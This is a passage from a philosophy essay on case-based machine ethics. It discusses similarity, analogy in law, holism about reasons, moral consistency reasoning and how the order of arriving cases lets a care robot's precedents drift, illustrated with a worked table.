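The robot retrieves the breakfast case with the first set of weights and Mr Brandt's with the second. Tversky also found that the set of things being compared affects which features people notice. People tend to ignore a feature that everything in the set shares until something without it is added.

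A formula can measure similarity precisely once somebody has chosen the features and weights, and the purpose of the comparison can guide that choice. A nurse deciding what to do about a refused drug, for example, has good reason to ignore the time of day. Goodman's argument therefore shows that a moral comparison needs a standard of relevance, but it doesn't settle whether people can supply one.

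ProEthica lets its user choose which components of the cases to compare. The care robot has no one to make that choice when it acts, so its designer has to fix the weights in advance for every patient it will meet.

Weights also don't help if the description of a case leaves out what matters. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, objects that designs for ethical machines usually take the relevant details as given. He imagines a robot whose only moral rule forbids it to knock down a tower of drinks cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down someone else's tower. But when the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight ahead, it obeys, because nobody has told it that driving forwards will knock the cans over. A case base would help only if the robot could recognise "go straight ahead" as a way of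 knocking down a tower.

Briggs's operator can also lie. He might claim that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is green, or that its owner has given it to him. If the robot stops believing anyone who has given it one bad order, it avoids these tricks but soon becomes useless, because people also give bad orders by mistake. Mrs Adler's nephew could similarly tell the care robot that she asked last night to have her tablet in her porridge. If the robot believes him, her case will closely resemble that of the patient who did ask for this, and the robot cannot detect the lie from the similarity score.

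### Do the cases do any work?

Goodman adds that the word "similar" becomes superfluous once we say how two things are similar. Saying that Mrs Adler and Mr Brandt are similar in having a side effect just means that both have one. For a related reason, some legal scholars doubt that precedents work by analogy.

Alexander and Sherwin (2008), in *The Mystification of Common-Law Reasoning*, conclude that nobody can reason by analogy. In their view, judges have only three methods, whatever they claim: moral reasoning, empirical reasoning and deduction from authoritative rules. The challenge to analogy is a dilemma. Suppose that the robot follows Mr Brandt's case because both patients refused a drug over a side effect that a later dose might avoid. It could then apply the principle "if a patient refuses a drug because of a side effect, ask whether the dose can move", and would no longer need Mr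 Brandt's case. Suppose instead that a nurse just sees that the two patients are alike. Another nurse might see Mrs Adler as more like a delirious patient, and the cases would not show which nurse was right.

Larry Alexander, in *Bad Beginnings* (1996), accepts that a precedent can bind later courts if it lays down a rule for them. Even a poor rule settles a question. Alexander and Sherwin think analogies would tend to lead judges into error without settling the question.

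Cass Sunstein, who described how people can agree on decisions without agreeing on a theory, defended analogy in 1993 by pointing to the modest principles they can share. Alexander illustrates this with three English cases about lost property. The courts let the finders keep a brooch from a window frame in a requisitioned house and some banknotes from a shop floor, but awarded the landowner two gold rings found at the bottom of a pool. People who would never agree on a theory of property might agree that the brooch is more like the banknotes than the rings. But Sunstein accepts that judges find a principle in the earlier cases and apply it, so the first half of the dilemma still applies to his account. Alexander complains that Sunstein's judges somehow just grasp the principle.

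In Scott Brewer's 1996 account of reasoning by analogy, a court that doubts which precedents to follow first guesses a rule that would distinguish them. Alexander summarises the account and gives the example of an 1896 case in which a New York court had to decide whether a steamboat company was liable for a theft from a passenger's cabin. Innkeepers were strictly liable for thefts from guests' rooms, so a guest didn't have to prove negligence, but railways were not strictly liable for thefts from sleeping cars. The court might try the rule "whoever lets a traveller a private room is strictly liable for thefts from it", if it regards a berth in a sleeping car as less than a private room.

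The court then looks for a rationale that would explain and justify this rule. For instance, guests in private rooms might depend more heavily on the honesty of the staff. If the rule, the rationale and the old cases don't fit together, the court adjusts the rule or the rationale and tries again. Only then does it apply the result to the steamboat. (The actual court held the company strictly liable, as a hotel would have been.)

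Brewer answers the dilemma by arguing that the cases help a court find and test the principle, even if the court then uses the principle to decide the new case. Alexander and Sherwin could accept much of this. Brewer compares his method to *reflective equilibrium*, in which people revise their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit, and Alexander and Sherwin regard reflective equilibrium as genuine moral reasoning. Part of the remaining dispute is about whether to call Brewer's method analogy, but designers still need to know whether a machine can discard its cases once it has a principle.

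The program GenEth learned a principle for a self-driving car from six cases. The car would behave the same if somebody deleted those cases after training, but an ethicist would need them to revise the principle. For example, if she added the case of the driver who swerves to avoid a child, she could write a clause that handled the swerve and, without the old cases to check it against, not notice that it reversed an earlier verdict.

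Feng and colleagues' case repository is more vulnerable to the second half of the dilemma because its ratings are unexplained. If a new legal question resembles one that the crowd workers thought deserved a specific answer and another that they thought deserved a refusal, the ratings don't show which resemblance should count. Horty's reason model partly addresses this problem, because each decision comes with a reason that constrains later decisions before anyone has a complete principle.

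*Cases and Judgments in Ethical Reasoning* (1992), a Georgetown University dissertation, reaches a compromise between the two sides. It finds that the casuistry of Jonsen and Toulmin and that of the philosopher Baruch Brody both need more help from general norms than they allow. In its model, neither norms nor judgements about cases always take priority, and each can correct the other. This seems the most defensible position, but it requires someone to make the corrections. None of the designs that choose actions on their own can determine that a principle has become less credible than a case that conflicts with it.

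### Reasons that change sides

Even a well-chosen feature may not matter in the same way in every case. The particularist Jonathan Dancy defends *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature can count in favour of one action but count against another, or not count at all. The pleasure a joke gives is usually a reason to tell it, but if the pleasure comes from watching somebody suffer, it makes the joke worse.

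Designs based on factors rule this out, because a factor always favours the same side. Suppose the care robot has a factor for patients who have refused help several days running, and treats it as a reason to respect the refusal. That makes sense for a lucid patient, because repeated refusals show she has made up her mind. But if a patient believes the staff are poisoning her, repeated refusals suggest that her delusion isn't passing.

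Under Horty's model, this mistake can force the robot to do the wrong thing. Suppose the deluded patient has refused help for four days. Serious harm is near, but waiting another hour would be tolerable. The nurse in charge overrides the refusal because of the harm and the delusion. Later, a second patient develops the same delusion and refuses help for the first time. The case is otherwise the same, but it lacks the factor for repeated refusals, which supposedly favours respecting them. The case for overriding must then be at least as strong as before, so the robot has to override the refusal. But the nurse may have acted only because the delusion had lasted four days, and she might have waited another hour before overriding the second patient's refusal.

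A defender of factors can reply that the designer described the feature too coarsely. The designer could replace it with two factors, "repeated refusals by a lucid patient" and "repeated refusals by a deluded patient", which favour opposite sides. This repairs the example, but only after somebody notices the problem. The number of factors can also grow quickly. If three yes-or-no circumstances might change a factor's direction, the designer has eight combinations to consider. Alcaraz and colleagues' weights can shrink or vanish when other considerations are present. This covers some of what Dancy describes, but not a reason that changes sides. Guarini's network could in principle learn such a reversal from examples, but couldn't explain it.

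Holism also weakens inferences from pairs of cases that differ in only one respect. In 1988 the philosopher Shelly Kagan used the term *additive fallacy* for the assumption that each feature contributes separately to the moral status of an act. Feng and colleagues' variants may show that children's ages matter when a game company sells its players' data, but that doesn't show they matter when the owner asks about a trademark. Testing every combination of features would soon become impractical, because ten yes-or-no dimensions allow ten single changes to a case but 1,024 combinations.

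Dancy thinks past cases can teach a person what to look out for and how a feature can matter, but cannot force a verdict on the next case. A nurse can use Mr Brandt's case this way by asking whether drowsiness and dizziness play the same role in the two refusals. The objection is much more serious for a robot that copies the old verdict without checking this. How often a factor that favours an action in one case counts against it in another is partly an empirical question. A designer working on one narrow kind of decision could ask nurses for examples of such reversals for each factor before the robot uses it.

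### The outlook of the judges

A machine that faithfully follows its judges will also repeat their mistakes. In 1991 the bioethicist John Arras questioned whether casuistry could be used to criticise norms that a society widely accepts, since it starts from cases on which people already agree. Tom Tomlinson argued in 1994 that casuistry achieves less than its supporters think and shares some weaknesses of the principle-based methods they want to replace. Alexander raises a similar worry about law, writing that bad beginnings would deform analogical reasoning if it existed.

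The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar are more hopeful. They think people can correct their moral errors by comparing cases, which they call *moral consistency reasoning*. In one of their examples, Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run in Nazi-occupied Norway, collapsed at a family's door. The Germans would have killed the family for hiding him, so the mother reluctantly decided they should give him up. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. The thought of anyone surrendering Marius repelled her. She could see no morally relevant difference between the two young men, so she changed her mind about Jan.

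Campbell also applies the method to Peter Singer's well-known argument about famine:

1. A reader feels that she must save a child from drowning in a pond, even if it ruins her new suit, but that she may spend the same money on luxuries while a child abroad starves.
2. She notices that the cases are similar but that her reactions to them differ.
3. She considers whether distance explains the difference. If distance doesn't seem morally relevant, she becomes uncomfortable with the inconsistency.
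4. She revises the reaction that she finds harder to defend, or suggests another difference. For example, many other people could feed the starving child.
5. To test that suggestion, she imagines a crowd standing idly around the pond. If she still feels that she must save the drowning child, the presence of other possible helpers doesn't explain the difference either.

This is a good reply to Arras, because the reader ends up criticising something most people around her accept, and does so without a complete moral theory. Campbell and Kumar support their account with psychological evidence, which they regard as tentative.

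But consistency alone doesn't determine which reaction should change. Marius's mother could have decided that the family in Oslo should surrender her son too, and Singer's reader could decide that she needn't save either child. The result also depends on which differences people accept as relevant. The mother's family could see Jan as one of their own, but if he had been a foreigner, they might have thought his nationality justified a different answer. They could have asked whether nationality should matter, but someone would have had to raise the question.

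A designer could apply the method to Chen and colleagues' pill-sorting robot by going back to the survey respondents and asking about a frustrated trainee pharmacist who makes the same mistake as the older adult. If they would allow the robot to lie to the older adult but not to the trainee, she could ask them to name a relevant difference. Some might answer that the trainee will be responsible for other people's pills. Others might realise that they had taken honesty towards older people less seriously.

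The robot couldn't do this itself. It describes people only by their performance and frustration, so the older adult and the trainee would look identical to it. A program can detect an inconsistency only if the case base records the feature behind it. For example, nurses on a ward might accept refusals from patients who speak fluently and challenge refusals from patients with strong accents. If nobody records accents, the nurses' verdicts will just look erratic. If the nurses instead challenge every patient's refusal, they are consistent, and the program has nothing to detect unless somebody adds a case from another ward.

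A program could still help by searching for similar cases with opposite verdicts. An archive of 650 opinions, roughly the size of the engineers' collection, contains 210,925 pairs, far more than a committee could read. SIROCCO or ProEthica might narrow these down to the closest matches. The committee would then have to decide whether the opposite verdicts in each pair resulted from prejudice, a real difference between the cases, or a change in professional standards since the 1950s.

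### The order in which cases arrive

An agent can go wrong by treating its own conclusions as precedents, even if the judges are fair and the standard of relevance is sound. A robot might, for example, rate each way of giving a patient medicine from 0 to 10 by how far it departs from what the patient wants. In the case rated 0, she has asked for her tablet in her porridge, and a nurse has ruled that this is permitted. In the case rated 10, she refused the tablet that morning, and the nurse has ruled that hiding it in the porridge is forbidden. For each new case, the robot would copy the verdict of the nearest stored case and then store the result.

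Three more cases fall at 4, 6.5 and 8. In the first, the patient agreed to the porridge a month ago and nobody has mentioned it since. In the second, nobody has ever asked her. In the third, she said last week that she would rather not have medicine in her food.

If the robot meets the cases in that order, it permits all three. The case at 4 is closer to 0 than to 10, so the robot permits it, and it becomes a precedent. The case at 6.5 is then 2.5 from 4 and 3.5 from 10, so the robot permits it too. The case at 8 is 1.5 from 6.5 and 2 from 10, so the robot also permits that one.

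In the reverse order, it forbids all three. The case at 8 is closest to 10, the case at 6.5 is closest to 8, and the case at 4 is 2.5 away from 6.5 but 4 away from 0. The table shows the results for all six orders.

| Order of arrival | Verdict on 4 | Verdict on 6.5 | Verdict on 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6.5, 8 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 4, 8, 6.5 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
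| 6.5, 4, 8 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 6.5, 8, 4 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 8, 4, 6.5 | Tie between 0 and 8 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 8, 6.5, 4 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The effect continues after these three patients. The robot that permitted everything will now permit any new case below 9, and the one that forbade everything will forbid any new case above 2. Two robots with the same program, the same nurse and the same three patients therefore disagree about every new case between 2 and 9, and each can cite a close precedent for its verdict.

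The best reply is that the fault lies in the storage rule, not in analogy. If the robot stores only the nurse's verdicts, it permits the case at 4 and forbids the other two, whatever order the three cases come in. But it then stops learning from its own work. Its boundary stays at 5 because the nurse happened to rule on 0 and 10, and she may not think 5 is the right place. If she adds a ruling that 6.5 is permitted, the boundary moves to 8.25, and the robot will permit the next case at 8. A patient at 8 who came before that ruling would still have received the opposite answer.

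The designer could instead make the robot ask the nurse whenever the nearest precedent is more than 2 points away. This limit doesn't prevent drift if the robot also stores its own verdicts. If cases arrive at 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6 and 7.5, each is 1.5 points from the one before, so the robot would permit them all without asking. The limit works better if only the nurse's verdicts count as precedents. The robot would then ask about any case between 2 and 8 at first, but after rulings on 4 and 6.5 it would have a human verdict within 2 points of every case on the scale.

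Real cases differ in more than one way, so this remedy requires many rulings. On a single scale, three well-placed rulings are enough to come within 2 points of every case. With five independent scales and the same limit on each, the nurse would have to make 243.

Another option is to store everything but recalculate the robot's own verdicts from the human rulings whenever someone adds one. Robots with the same human rulings would then always end up with the same case base, whatever order the cases came in. But the robot would sometimes reverse its earlier verdicts, and staff who had relied on them would need to know which ones had changed.

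Two of the older designs have some protection against drift. The Casuist BDI-Agent's evaluator scores each action afresh, so a bad precedent doesn't automatically pass on its label. MoralDM apparently stored dilemmas it had solved itself, but its rules can override its analogies, which limits the effect of a bad precedent. When the rules give no answer, as with the dilemma about Israeli settlements, MoralDM relies on its stored dilemmas alone, and the order in which it processed them could affect its decision.
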